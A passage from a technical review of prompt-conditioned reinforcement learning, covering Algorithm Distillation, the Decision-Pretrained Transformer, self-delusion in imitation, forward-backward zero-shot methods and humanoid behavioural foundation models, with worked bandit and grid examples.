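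Pong and colleagues (2021) instead add a phase of online training. After learning from the offline data, the agent explores without receiving rewards. A reward model learned from the offline data labels the new episodes, and the agent continues training on them. The encoder thus learns from prompts that the agent collected itself, but the method no longer uses only a fixed dataset. It also depends on the reward model being accurate in states that the original collectors may never have visited.

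## The agent's own history as the prompt

An agent that gathers its own prompt and compresses it into a task vector can start with a wrong vector and then collect data that fail to correct it. In-context reinforcement learning avoids the compression by having a transformer read the agent's growing history directly, usually across several episodes. Most offline work of this kind builds on two imitation methods. Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer to predict the next action of an agent that is still learning, while the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best action for the task.

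### Algorithm Distillation

When a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains on a task, its early episodes are clumsy and its later ones are better. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, call the complete record a *learning history*. They save such histories from many tasks and train a transformer to predict every action from what came before it, with the loss

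−Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the current observation and hₜ₋₁ contains all earlier observations, actions and rewards. This is behaviour cloning, but the cloned behaviour improves over the sequence. To predict the tenth episode from the first nine, the network must infer the learner's policy so far and its next improvement. At test time the agent starts with an empty history, acts, and adds each step to its input. The network then predicts what a slightly more experienced learner would do.

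Most of the tests used small grids. In Dark Room, the agent sees only its own position on a 9 × 9 grid and receives a reward at a hidden goal. Dark Key-to-Door hides both a key and a door, which gives 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. Laskin and colleagues trained on 2,000 learning histories for these grids and 4,000 for a three-dimensional water maze seen through a camera. The trained agent improved over its test episodes in all of these environments, and reached near-optimal returns on key-and-door tasks that were mostly absent from training. A transformer trained only on expert trajectories failed to explore or improve in most settings.

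Near-optimal learning in the grids required a context of two to four episodes, though some improvement appeared with a context of about one. A shorter context doesn't contain enough history to show that one episode was better than the last.

The distilled agent needed fewer episodes to learn than the algorithm it had copied. In the grid tasks, that algorithm ran 100 copies of its agent in parallel, so each copy's record shows progress that came partly from the other 99. Training on only every tenth episode of a single agent's history also made the distilled agent learn faster. Moeini and colleagues cite similar evidence that the rate of improvement in the training histories affects how quickly the trained agent improves. However, the original algorithms reached slightly higher final returns.

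A test with ten-armed bandits is the best-known evidence of transfer beyond the training distribution. The rewarding arms were odd-numbered 95 per cent of the time in training and even-numbered 95 per cent of the time in testing. Algorithm Distillation did almost as well as UCB, the hand-designed algorithm that had produced its training histories. But rewarding even-numbered arms also occurred in training, though rarely, so the test only changed how often familiar tasks occurred.

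### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) is trained to predict the optimal action in a query state, given that state and a set of transitions from the same task. The transitions may come from random or incompetent behaviour, because only the action label has to be good.

Under ideal training, prompting the agent with its own history amounts to posterior sampling. The agent acts as if it had drawn one task at random, according to each task's probability given the transitions in that history.

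A bandit with two arms shows the effect. In task A, arm A pays out with probability 0.75 and arm B with probability 0.25. In task B, the probabilities are reversed. Both tasks are equally common in training. Every result is three times as likely in one task as in the other, so it changes the odds by a factor of three:

| Latest pull | Result | Odds of task A to task B | Chance of choosing arm A next |
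|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| Arm A | No payout | 1 : 3 | 0.25 |
| Arm B | Payout | 1 : 9 | 0.10 |
| Arm B | No payout | 1 : 3 | 0.25 |
| Arm B | Payout | 1 : 9 | 0.10 |

The agent tries both arms while it is uncertain and settles on one as evidence accumulates, although the training objective has no explicit exploration term. This works only if the agent samples its actions. When the record is fixed and the agent cannot learn more, it can take the most probable action.

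Lee and colleagues trained DPT on five-armed bandits and found that it matched UCB and Thompson sampling, the standard form of posterior sampling for bandits. In another experiment, the arms' rewards followed a hidden linear pattern, and the training transitions came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored it. DPT still used the pattern, and nearly matched an algorithm that had been given it in advance. DPT could surpass the algorithm that collected its data because its training labels were the optimal actions.

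DPT was tested in a 10 × 10 Dark Room on 20 goals that were not in the training data. Given records of random walks with an average return of 1.1, it achieved an average return of 61.5. If the record included a step onto the goal, DPT went straight there. Algorithm Distillation gained less from random records because it learns to produce a policy that is better than the one in its history, but not necessarily the best one.

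The theory does not fully explain this result, because an exact posterior over the training goals gives no weight to any other goal. Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on *regret*, the reward lost by comparison with the optimal policy. The bound is proportional to a number C, which must be at least the ratio of any task's frequency in testing to its frequency in training. If a group of tasks made up 5 per cent of training and 95 per cent of testing, C would be 19. If a test task never occurs in training, no finite C exists, so the bound gives no guarantee. The network evidently generalised from nearby goals, which makes this a case of within-range transfer.

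### Why suitable data are rare

Few existing datasets meet either method's requirements. Algorithm Distillation needs records of whole training runs on many separate tasks, including the early failures, but robot datasets usually contain demonstrations by competent operators. Producing thousands of learning histories also means running online reinforcement learning thousands of times. This is practical in a simulator, but offline learning was supposed to avoid it on real machines.

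DPT can use unordered transitions, but it needs the optimal action for any state that training might query. A recording contains only the action that its collector took, so the labels must come from a policy that already solves the task and can still be run on new states. Lee and colleagues found that this policy does not have to be perfect. They trained a separate agent on each of 80 Dark Room tasks, took the transitions from the agents' training records and the labels from the trained agents, and obtained about the same performance as with optimal labels.

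Artificial learning histories can replace real ones and are easier to produce. Moeini and colleagues describe a method that adds a lot of noise to a demonstrator's actions at first, then gradually reduces it. The resulting sequence resembles learning, but the method still requires a competent demonstrator for every training task.

### Learning from poor histories

Algorithm Distillation's loss trains the network to predict every action in the same way, whether or not it earned a reward. If the learning histories stop before the agent has improved much, the best prediction of its next action is another poor one. DPT has the same weakness in its labels, since a network that imitates bad labels will act badly even with an informative prompt.

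Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, keep the transformer and its history but train it to estimate returns. In the simplest version, Q(h, a) is the estimated return after action a given history h, and training moves it towards

r + γ max Q(h′, a′)

where h′ is the history one step later and the maximum is over the next action a′. An action that the original learner rarely chose can then receive a high value if good rewards followed it. They compared three versions in the grids:

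- IC-DQN uses this rule with no special protection against overestimating actions that are missing from the data.
- IC-CQL adds a penalty that lowers the estimates for such actions.
- IC-IQL learns values without relying on the estimates for such actions, and in the grids also includes the CQL penalty.

The score was the area under the curve of returns over successive test episodes, divided by the same area for the expert. On unseen grid tasks, the average improvement over Algorithm Distillation was 28.8 per cent for IC-CQL, 23.7 per cent for IC-IQL and 16.6 per cent for IC-DQN, even though Algorithm Distillation had received more tuning.

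The advantage depended on the data. Tarasov and colleagues split each learning history into early, middle and late thirds. Trained on only the early third, Algorithm Distillation never scored above 0.4, and IC-DQN did best. With only the late third, which is close to expert behaviour, Algorithm Distillation was competitive when the data covered many goals, and IC-DQN fell well behind the two cautious methods. Shuffling the episodes removed the improvement that Algorithm Distillation is designed to copy, and the value-based methods then beat it in all but one comparison.

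XLand-MiniGrid is a harder set of grid tasks. With 1 per cent of an existing dataset, Algorithm Distillation scored 0.22 on it and the value-based methods scored between 0.40 and 0.46. In earlier work, Algorithm Distillation needed 100 times as much data and more than three times as many test episodes to reach a mean performance of about 0.4.

On simulated robots, IC-TD3, a value-based method with no offline safeguard, did worse than Algorithm Distillation. With an added imitation term that kept its actions close to the data, it did better than Algorithm Distillation on most datasets and tied on near-expert data. The safeguard became essential because a robot has a continuous range of possible actions, most of which never appear in the data, so there are many more chances to overestimate an action's value.

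*Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) also brings value estimates into in-context learning. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior* (Berkes, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) presents SPICE, which adds an explicit measure of uncertainty. SPICE trains an ensemble of networks to estimate returns and uses their combined estimates as a prior. At test time it updates this prior with the rewards in the agent's history, then chooses the action with the highest upper confidence bound. It would therefore choose an action with an estimated return of 5 and a margin of 3 over one with an estimate of 6 and a margin of 1. If poor training data made the first estimate too high, trying that action gives the agent evidence to correct it.

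Berkes and colleagues prove that SPICE's regret grows at the optimal rate in bandits and in tasks with fixed-length episodes, even when it is trained only on suboptimal trajectories. They also report that SPICE makes near-optimal decisions on unseen tasks and has much lower regret than earlier in-context methods.

*Mixture-of-Experts Meets In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) introduces T2MIR, which changes the network instead of the objective. When two tasks require opposite actions in the same state, their updates to shared weights can cancel out. T2MIR replaces one layer in each transformer block with two parallel groups of small subnetworks, called experts. In one group, a router sends each token to a few experts, so different experts can process states, actions and rewards. In the other, a router chooses experts for the whole sequence, so different tasks can use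 different weights.

An additional loss trains the task router to give similar representations to trajectories from the same task and different ones to trajectories from different tasks. Task-vector encoders trained with comparable losses sometimes learned to recognise the data collector, and this router could do the same. Wu and colleagues built versions for both Algorithm Distillation and DPT and report that they outperform a range of baselines. Both versions keep the original imitation objectives, so the Algorithm Distillation version still needs histories that show improvement, and the DPT version still needs good action labels.

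### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

In the two-armed example, the odds rightly changed only with the payouts, because the agent chose its arms without knowing the task. An expert who knows the task chooses differently, so the expert's choices are also clues to the task. A sequence model trained on expert records learns to use those clues. At run time, however, the actions in its history are its own, chosen without knowing the task.

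Suppose the expert in the training data picks the better arm 90 per cent of the time. A pull of arm A is then nine times as likely in task A as in task B. The model begins in task B, picks arm A at random and receives no payout. The missing payout favours task B by three to one, but the model also counts its own choice as nine-to-one evidence for task A. The combined odds are 3 : 1 in favour of the wrong task, and every further failure makes them worse:

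| Failed pulls of arm A | Correct odds of A to B | Odds if the pulls count as an expert's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| 1 | 1 : 3 | 3 : 1 |
| 2 | 1 : 9 | 9 : 1 |
| 3 | 1 : 27 | 27 : 1 |

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this *self-delusion*. They simulated a five-armed bandit in which the expert picks the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. In two of three sample runs, the model that counted its own actions as evidence settled on a wrong arm. In one of these, it chose the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and received five payouts. When the model counted the payouts as evidence but not its own actions, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm.

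Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a similar bandit across many levels of expert error and feedback noise. In the bad cases, the learner never switched from its first arm and was still right just one time in five after 2,000 steps. A small change in either level could determine whether the learner succeeded. Both learners applied Bayes' rule exactly, so a larger network or more expert data would not have fixed the problem.

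A less reliable expert made the fault less common, and the two-armed example shows why. If the expert picks the better arm only 60 per cent of the time, a pull of arm A favours task A by 1.5 to 1. A failed pull then halves the odds of task A, and a payout multiplies them by 4.5. In task B, arm A pays out about once in four pulls, so four typical pulls multiply the odds of task A by 0.5³ × 4.5, or about 0.56. The evidence from the payouts gradually outweighs the evidence from the choice of arm. With the 90 per cent expert, the same four pulls multiply the odds of task A by 729.

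Swamy and colleagues found a related problem on a simulated running robot. The expert knew the target speed, while the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving a behaviour-cloning policy the last five steps lowered its return, even though a history should help when the target speed is hidden. The return did not fall as sharply for a policy trained with DAgger, which asks the expert for the correct action in states the learner has reached.

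Training on interaction removes the fault because the histories then contain the learner's own actions. In the scheme that Ortega and colleagues propose, the learner acts, its action goes into the history, and the expert reveals what it would have done instead, which the loss uses as the target. The learner's past actions now predict the expert's answer only through their effects, so the network learns not to treat them as clues. Swamy and colleagues prove that interactive imitation can eventually match the expert's average reward, mainly on the conditions that the history eventually reveals what the expert knew and that early mistakes are recoverable. If a robot breaks during its first attempt, neither condition holds in practice.

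Expert recordings alone cannot supply this training. When the learner departs from the recorded action, the recording does not show what would have happened next or what the expert would then have done. Ortega and colleagues note that even a dataset containing every possible sequence would not solve the problem if the expert's knowledge of the task remained hidden. They add that the fault has little effect when observations clearly identify the task.

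DPT can avoid the fault without interaction during training, because its transitions and its labels come from different policies. Lee and colleagues call a set of transitions *compliant* if each action depends only on the current state and the earlier transitions, not on other knowledge of the task. Random behaviour produces compliant transitions, as does an algorithm that learns the task from scratch. Transitions biased towards expert actions are not compliant, and DPT behaved differently when Lee and colleagues trained it on such data.

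If a learning history is complete, its actions carry no information about the task beyond what the history already records. In the parallel runs used for Algorithm Distillation, each copy of the agent also acted on what the other copies had discovered, so its recorded actions carried extra information about the task. The good results in the grid environments suggest that this did little harm there.

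### Histories that go stale

Everything so far assumes that the task stays the same while the history grows. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys what happens when the task changes. The action that earned the most reward in the past may no longer be the best one, and old transitions may reflect dynamics that no longer hold. An agent with fixed weights has to infer both the current task and which parts of its history still apply.

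The two-armed bandit shows how a long history can slow adaptation. Suppose the agent has pulled arm A 40 times in task A, with 30 payouts and 10 failures. The odds favour task A by 3²⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The task then changes to B without warning. Arm A now pays out a quarter of the time, so it takes about 40 more pulls for the failures to cancel the old evidence. If the network's input included only the last 10 pulls, the odds would typically be even after about five. However, a short window makes it easier for a run of bad luck to mislead the network when the task hasn't changed, and it discards evidence that would be useful if the old task returned.

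Tarasov and colleagues measured a related failure with a grid called Janus. On average, half of the training histories came from a grid with normal controls and half from a grid with altered controls, such as reversed directions. No history contained both. At test time, one half of the grid used the normal controls and the other half used the altered ones, so what the agent had learned about the controls on one side became wrong when it crossed the middle.

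Agents tested under a single set of controls did about equally well with either set. In the mixed grid, performance fell under both sets, but much further under one. The value-based agents still outperformed Algorithm Distillation, but the cautious versions had no advantage over IC-DQN. The drop cannot be attributed entirely to outdated evidence, because training never rewarded the network for noticing a change of controls within a history.

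A longer prompt does not in itself seem to hurt performance when the task is fixed and the history is good. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) varied the number of expert transitions in the prompt from 500 to 4,000 on unseen tasks. Scores rose in three of ten domains and stayed about the same in the others. Prompt-DT did worse with longer prompts in Ant-dir, but the cause may have been poor episodes in the prompt rather than its length.

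Run and Ding argue that average returns on held-out tasks do not show whether an agent can cope with change. They recommend measuring how quickly it recovers after a change, how much outdated evidence harms it, and whether it can reuse old evidence when a previous task returns.

### Vintix and training across domains

*Vintix* (2025) extended Algorithm Distillation from small grids to several kinds of robot and industrial control. According to Polubarov and colleagues, it adapted well on its training tasks but had limited performance on unseen ones. *Vintix II* uses DPT instead and trains on 709.7 million transitions from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot hands, driving, and heating and cooling in buildings. It reserves another 46 tasks from the same domains for testing.

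The transformer has 928 million parameters and reads up to 4,096 transitions. It generates actions from random noise, so repeated samples differ when the task is uncertain. As the prompt grew from zero to 500 expert transitions, the sampled actions became steadily more concentrated, which is consistent with posterior sampling.

The training transitions came from demonstrators with varying amounts of noise added to their actions, and the demonstrators also supplied the labels. Because each demonstrator had already mastered its task, these transitions are not compliant, and the network could learn to use its own actions as clues.

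Polubarov and colleagues tested Vintix II on the unseen tasks both with a fixed prompt of up to 2,500 expert transitions and with an empty history that the agent filled by acting. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 per cent and the demonstrator 100 per cent. With expert prompts, the agent scored 102 per cent in driving, 100 per cent in ControlGym, a collection of control problems, and 92 and 78 per cent in two building-energy domains. Starting from an empty history gave about the same results in eight of the ten domains.

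These figures may reflect the similarity of the tasks more than learning from history. On training tasks in driving and ControlGym, the agent was already close to the demonstrator in its first episode, when it had almost no history to read. If one general driving policy works on most roads, the agent needs to infer little about the task on an unseen road. Running the agent on the unseen tasks with its history kept empty would show how much the history contributes.

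The two exceptions were Meta-World, where a robot arm had to perform five manipulation tasks that were not among its 45 training tasks, and Bi-DexHands, where two robot hands faced unseen tasks. In both, the agent did worse when it started with an empty history than when it was given expert demonstrations. With demonstrations, Vintix II improved on the original Vintix by 63 per cent in Meta-World and 17 per cent in Bi-DexHands. It also scored 8.2 per cent higher in Meta-World than REGENT, an earlier agent that retrieves relevant steps from its demonstrations. When the manipulation task was familiar and only the goal position was new, Vintix II reached 85 per cent of the demonstrator's performance without demonstrations.

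Self-collected histories were therefore enough to find a new goal for a known skill, but fell short on new kinds of task. Polubarov and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to weak exploration at test time. An agent that never gets a drawer to move has no successful step in its history to build on, whereas a demonstration supplies one. Vintix II also has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks with the same observations and actions, so it cannot run on a robot whose sensors or joints do not match one of those groups.

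## Reward functions as prompts

An agent that starts with an empty history must find some reward before it can infer the task from that history. If the user can write down the reward function, they can give it to the policy directly. In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, a policy trains on recorded transitions that contain no rewards. At test time it receives a reward function for the same environment and must act well without further training or planning.

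The user can supply the reward function as a formula, such as 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere, or as a sample of states with their rewards. The main methods convert either form into a task vector z with a fixed calculation, whereas the encoders described earlier had to learn how to infer z from transitions.

### Successor features

Suppose a list of d numbers, φ(s), describes each state s. The *successor features* of an action are the expected discounted sum of these numbers over the states that follow it:

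ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent visits after taking action a in state s and then following some policy. Suppose also that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = φ(s)·z, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The expected return is then ψ(s, a)·z. A new reward changes only the weights z, so the agent can reuse its predictions ψ(s, a).

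However, ψ depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on the reward. *Universal* successor features therefore take z as an extra input, and the policy picks the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)·z. Training uses randomly drawn values of z, each of which defines an artificial reward φ(s)·z, so the data need no reward labels.

If ψ is exact, the policy is optimal for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The method does not specify the features, so engineers have to choose them by hand or learn them by another method.

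### The forward-backward method

Touati and Ollivier solved this problem in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) by learning the features and their successor features together. Their method, forward-backward representations or FB, starts from the *successor measure* M(s, a, s⁺), the expected discounted number of future visits to state s⁺ after action a in state s. Two networks, F and B, approximate it:

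M(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) ρ(s⁺)

Here ρ(s⁺) is the share of the dataset in state s⁺. F summarises the future that follows an action, and B summarises how a state can be reached. Training compares predictions at successive steps, because the predicted visits to any state should equal one visit if the agent reaches it next, plus γ times the visits predicted from the next step onwards.

The return is the sum, over all states, of visits multiplied by reward. Replacing the visits with F · Bρ and taking F outside the sum gives F(s, a, z) multiplied by the dataset average of r(s)B(s). The method uses that average as the task vector:

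z = average over the dataset of r(s)B(s)

π_z(s) = the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z

To start a new task, the program computes the reward for a sample of recorded states, averages r(s)B(s) over them to get z, and runs the policy π_z. With continuous actions, a separate network learns to approximate the best action.

### A grid with four cells

One example is a two-by-two grid where the robot can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. B gives each cell's position as two numbers: north-west is (−1, 1), north-east (1, 1), south-west (−1, −1) and south-east (1, −1). All four cells are equally common in the data, and γ is 0.5.

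The new task gives a reward of 1 in the north-east cell and 0 elsewhere. Only one of the four cells contributes to the average, so z = (1, 1)/4 = (0.25, 0.25).

The robot starts in the north-west cell. After its first action, π_z takes a shortest route to the north-east cell and stays there. With these values of B, F is simply the discounted sum of B over the cells the robot will visit:

| First action | Discounted future visits | F | F · z | True return |
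|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | North-east 2 | (2, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Stay | North-west 1, north-east 1 | (0, 2) | 0.5 | 1 |
| South | South-west 1, south-east 0.5, north-east 0.5 | (0, −1) | −0.25 | 0.5 |

The robot correctly moves east, although the estimated returns are wrong because two numbers per cell cannot express this reward exactly. Instead, z represents the reward B(s)·z, which is 0.5 in the north-east, 0 in the north-west and south-east, and −0.5 in the south-west. The north-east cell still has the highest reward, so the errors do no harm here.

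### Rewards outside the features

The formula for z gives a result for any requested reward, and the user gets no warning when the features cannot express that reward. In that case, z represents the closest reward the features can express, measured by average squared error over the dataset. This approximation is called the projection of the reward, and *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) explains that the agent follows the policy that is best for it.

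Suppose the user asks for the rewards in the second column below. The average of r(s)B(s) is (−0.125, 0.175), which represents the rewards in the third column:

| Cell | Requested reward | Reward the policy maximises |
|---|---|---|
| North-east | 1 | 0.05 |
| South-west | 0.9 | −0.05 |
| North-west | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| South-east | 0 | −0.3 |

The robot goes to the north-west cell and stays there, collecting a reward of 0.6 per step, although an adjacent cell gives 1. If the rewards were 1 in the north-east and south-west and 0 in the other two cells, z would be (0, 0) and every action would score the same.

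The same thing can happen to the running robot. Suppose its only feature is its speed minus 1.5, and the recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 3. This feature can represent only "faster is better" or "slower is better". A request for a speed of 2 becomes "faster is better", because 2 is above the average, and the robot runs as fast as it can.

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts successor features, which are limited to features chosen in advance, with FB, which can in theory represent any reward. The difference is smaller in practice, because FB with a finite number of dimensions is also guaranteed to be optimal only for weighted sums of its learned features (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022, *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*). The guarantee covers a new task only if its reward is such a sum and the data show the consequences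 of the actions the task needs.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact version needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions, which means infinitely many for a robot with continuous joint angles. With any fewer, the estimated returns can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. This is a worst-case result, and as the first grid example shows, wrong estimates can still lead to the right action.

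Well-chosen features can also cover many tasks with few dimensions. Touati and colleagues give the example of n cells arranged in a circle, with actions that move left or right. Two features, the cosine and sine of the cell's angle, are enough to produce an optimal policy for reaching any of the n cells.

### Results from offline data

Touati and colleagues ran the first broad test of these methods, comparing FB with ten ways of choosing successor features on 13 tasks. The tasks involved reaching goals in a maze and controlling three simulated walking or running robots. The data came from agents that had explored without task rewards. For the robots, 10,000 states and their rewards specified each task.

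FB reached 81 per cent of the score of offline TD3, a standard algorithm that trained separately on each task using its rewards. With the best of the three exploration datasets, FB reached 85 per cent. The best successor features, Laplacian features, reached 74 per cent. They are trained to be similar for consecutive states and different overall.

In the maze, features from several common learning methods failed completely. Touati and colleagues believe these methods had little to learn because the state was already a pair of coordinates. Coordinates describe the state perfectly well, but a weighted sum of them is highest at an edge of the maze, so it cannot express a reward for reaching a goal in the middle.

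The good scores depended on data from agents designed to explore. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, trained FB on data from three kinds of collector. RND seeks out unfamiliar states, DIAYN practises a set of distinct skills, and the third collector acts at random. The table gives typical returns over 17 tasks in four environments. The last two columns are versions of FB with added penalties:

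| Training data | FB | Penalty on estimated returns | Penalty on predicted visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND, full | 389 | 390 | 396 |
| DIAYN, full | 269 | 280 | 283 |
| Random, full | 111 | 131 | 133 |
| All three, full | 256 | 267 | 271 |
| All three, cut to 100,000 transitions each | 99 | 148 | 136 |

Collecting the data with random actions instead of RND reduced FB's score by 71 per cent. Cutting the datasets to 100,000 transitions reduced it by 61 per cent on average. The scores fell because FB overestimated the value of actions missing from the data, a common problem in offline learning. On smaller and poorer datasets, its estimated returns rose while its actual returns fell.

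The penalties lower the estimates for missing actions, as in conservative methods for single tasks, but for all task vectors. Jeen and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a maze by deleting every leftward action from the data. The remaining data were enough to reach either of two goals, but FB overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither. The version with a penalty on estimated returns reached both.

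On the reduced datasets, that version also scored 20 per cent higher than CQL, a conservative algorithm that trained on each task using that task's rewards. But on narrow data, recorded from agents pursuing a single task, FB achieved only a tenth of CQL's score. The penalties raised FB's score by a factor of 5.6 to 6.8, but it was still lower than CQL's.

FB also has a problem that more data would not necessarily solve. F predicts the future under the policy π_z, but π_z is defined by F, so each changes when the other does. Zheng and colleagues trained FB in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the correct answer. After 100,000 updates, FB had still not converged to that answer.

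One-step FB instead predicts future visits under the fixed policy that collected the data. For a new reward, it then picks the actions that look best under those predictions. This gives up some optimality in principle, but improved results in eight of ten domains. Average returns rose from 246 to 645 on a four-legged robot and from 271 to 378 on the running robot, but fell from 400 to 379 on a walking one. Many of the other gains were small, such as a rise from 2 to 3 per cent in success at moving a single cube.

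### A better task vector for the same policy

Some failures come from the calculation of z, even when the policy is good enough. The standard calculation minimises the average error over all recorded states. If only a few states have a high reward, it can fit the many low-reward states well but the important ones badly.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that the loss in return is at most the largest error in the represented reward multiplied by the difference between the states that the chosen policy and the optimal one visit. An incorrect reward therefore doesn't reduce the return if it leads to the same state visits as the optimal policy, as in the first grid example. Their method, BLS, starts from the usual z and adjusts it to separate high-reward states from the rest, while keeping the represented rewards close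 to the original fit. The adjustment takes about a second and leaves the policy's weights unchanged.

On nine navigation and manipulation tasks from the offline benchmark OGBench, BLS raised FB's average success rate from 40.8 to 44.8 per cent. With TD-JEPA, another way of learning features, it rose from 32.6 to 45.3 per cent. The policies were the same, so these gains came entirely from better task vectors.

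Adding more features did not have the same effect. In one maze, with features from a method called HILP, the standard calculation succeeded in 74.3 per cent of attempts with 50 features and 9.2 per cent with 500. BLS succeeded in 80 to 88 per cent with every feature count from 25 to 1,000. More features can express more rewards, but they make it harder to find the right weights from the same number of reward samples.

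Absolute scores on these benchmarks should be treated with caution. Tu and colleagues report that standard FB succeeds 50.4 per cent of the time at moving a single cube, while Zheng and colleagues report 2 per cent on what appears to be the same task. Zheng and colleagues say they reimplemented every method because earlier papers also reported inconsistent results.

### Humanoid robots

Researchers call a policy a *behavioural foundation model* when one network can carry out many tasks specified by rewards, goals or motions. The best-known humanoid models interacted with a simulator during training, so their results do not show how well a policy trained only on a fixed dataset would perform.

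Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained Meta Motivo to control a simulated human body, using 30 million steps of online interaction and no task rewards. They added a training term to encourage movements like those in about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings, which contained no actions. On 45 new reward functions, the model scored 61 per cent as high as agents trained separately on each one. A larger version with 288 million parameters reached 72 per cent. Both did poorly on tasks unlike the recorded motions, such as moving along the ground.

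Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained an offline version of FB on all 30 million transitions that an online agent had collected. It did substantially worse than the online agent, despite having the same varied data. But it also lacked the term that encouraged human-like movement, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of interaction.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, applied the approach to a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. They again trained the policy online in simulation, varying masses and friction to prepare it for the real robot. Without further training, the robot followed simple rewards for walking speed, wrist height and crouching. Adding two rewards combined their behaviours, so that the robot could, for example, walk backwards with raised arms.

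BFM-Zero's features describe only the robot's own body, so they cannot express a reward for raising a shutter. In *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) nevertheless got the same frozen policy to lift a shutter and walk under it in simulation. They searched for a sequence of task vectors by simulating many candidates and measuring their effects on the shutter. The policy could already produce the necessary movements, but no reward prompt could specify them.

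*I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the position of a box and its contact with the hands to the features, and trains with online exploration and two offline sets of recorded motions. The user writes a reward for each phase of a task, such as grasping, carrying and lowering, and the program switches between the resulting vectors. I-BFM carried boxes successfully in 94.3 per cent of attempts. When the robot had fallen over, it succeeded in 89.3 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for a method based on planning. The training data included recordings of carrying, pushing and kicking, so these results show robust use of familiar skills, not transfer to new kinds of interaction.

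*P-BFM* (2026) adds terrain perception to the policy's input. The reward still determines the task vector, and the policy adapts its movements to the ground.

### Rewards compared with demonstrations

A reward prompt requires a function that the program can evaluate on recorded states, along with a sample of those states. Unlike a demonstration, it does not require anyone to have performed the task. To request a running speed of 2.7, the user only changes one number in a formula. But many household tasks are easy to demonstrate and hard to write as a formula. For example, it is difficult to define a reward for folding a shirt in terms of the positions of the cloth.

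Decision Transformers also receive reward information, but their target return specifies only how much reward to collect, not what earns it. Jeen and colleagues note that such sequence models have no robust way to generalise to new reward functions at test time.

FB can also take demonstrations as prompts. To reach a single state g, it uses z = B(g), and to imitate a recording, it can average B over the recorded states. Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero can therefore each follow rewards and motions with a single policy, and both models did better with motions. Meta Motivo reached 80 to 88 per cent of the specialists' scores on motions, depending on the measure, and 61 per cent on rewards. BFM-Zero performed 2.5 per cent worse on motions and 26 per cent worse on rewards than an idealised version with full information and fixed physics. The measures differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

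Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why BFM-Zero did worse on rewards. Many of the rewards were sparse, which makes small errors more damaging, and the program estimated z from a small random sample of states. For one reward, repeating the calculation with new samples occasionally produced a very poor policy. A recorded motion supplies the relevant states directly, which avoids this source of error.

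Rewards also leave details unspecified. A reward for raised arms does not constrain the legs, and BFM-Zero produced several different postures for one such reward. Meta Motivo's motion-capture data helped fill in such details. Human judges found Meta Motivo's behaviour more natural than the specialist agents' in 83 per cent of reward tasks.

Demonstrations have the opposite fault, because they include details that may not matter. On the four-cell grid, suppose a demonstrator walks from the south-west to the south-east and then to the north-east, which is the goal. The average of B over these cells is (1/3, −1/3), and the reward it represents is highest in the south-east. The robot would go there and stay, because the average includes the cells along the route as well as the goal. BFM-Zero reduces this problem by averaging over a short window that moves along the recording, so the robot follows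 the motion step by step.

A reward prompt avoids the context shift that caused errors in the earlier task-vector encoders, because no unfamiliar agent has to collect a prompt. The user can still specify the wrong reward, or one that the features cannot express. A reward prompt also cannot adapt the policy to a robot that has become heavier, because F still predicts the future under the dynamics it learned in training.

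## Instructions and videos as prompts for robots

Many tasks that are hard to express as a reward function are easy to describe in a sentence or show on video. General-purpose robot policies therefore usually take a written instruction as their prompt, and a few take a video. Neither contains the robot's motor commands, so the policy has to generate them from what it learned in training.

### Building a robot policy on a language model

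A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as a *vision-language model*, a network trained on large collections of images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. *APT* describes two ways to make this network produce actions. One is to divide each motor command into a fixed set of values and add these to the network's vocabulary, so that it outputs actions as it outputs words. The other is to attach an *action expert*, a second network that takes the first network's internal features as input and generates continuous motor commands. Many recent VLAs, including π0 and π0.5, have an action expert because fixed values are poorly suited to delicate, continuous movement.

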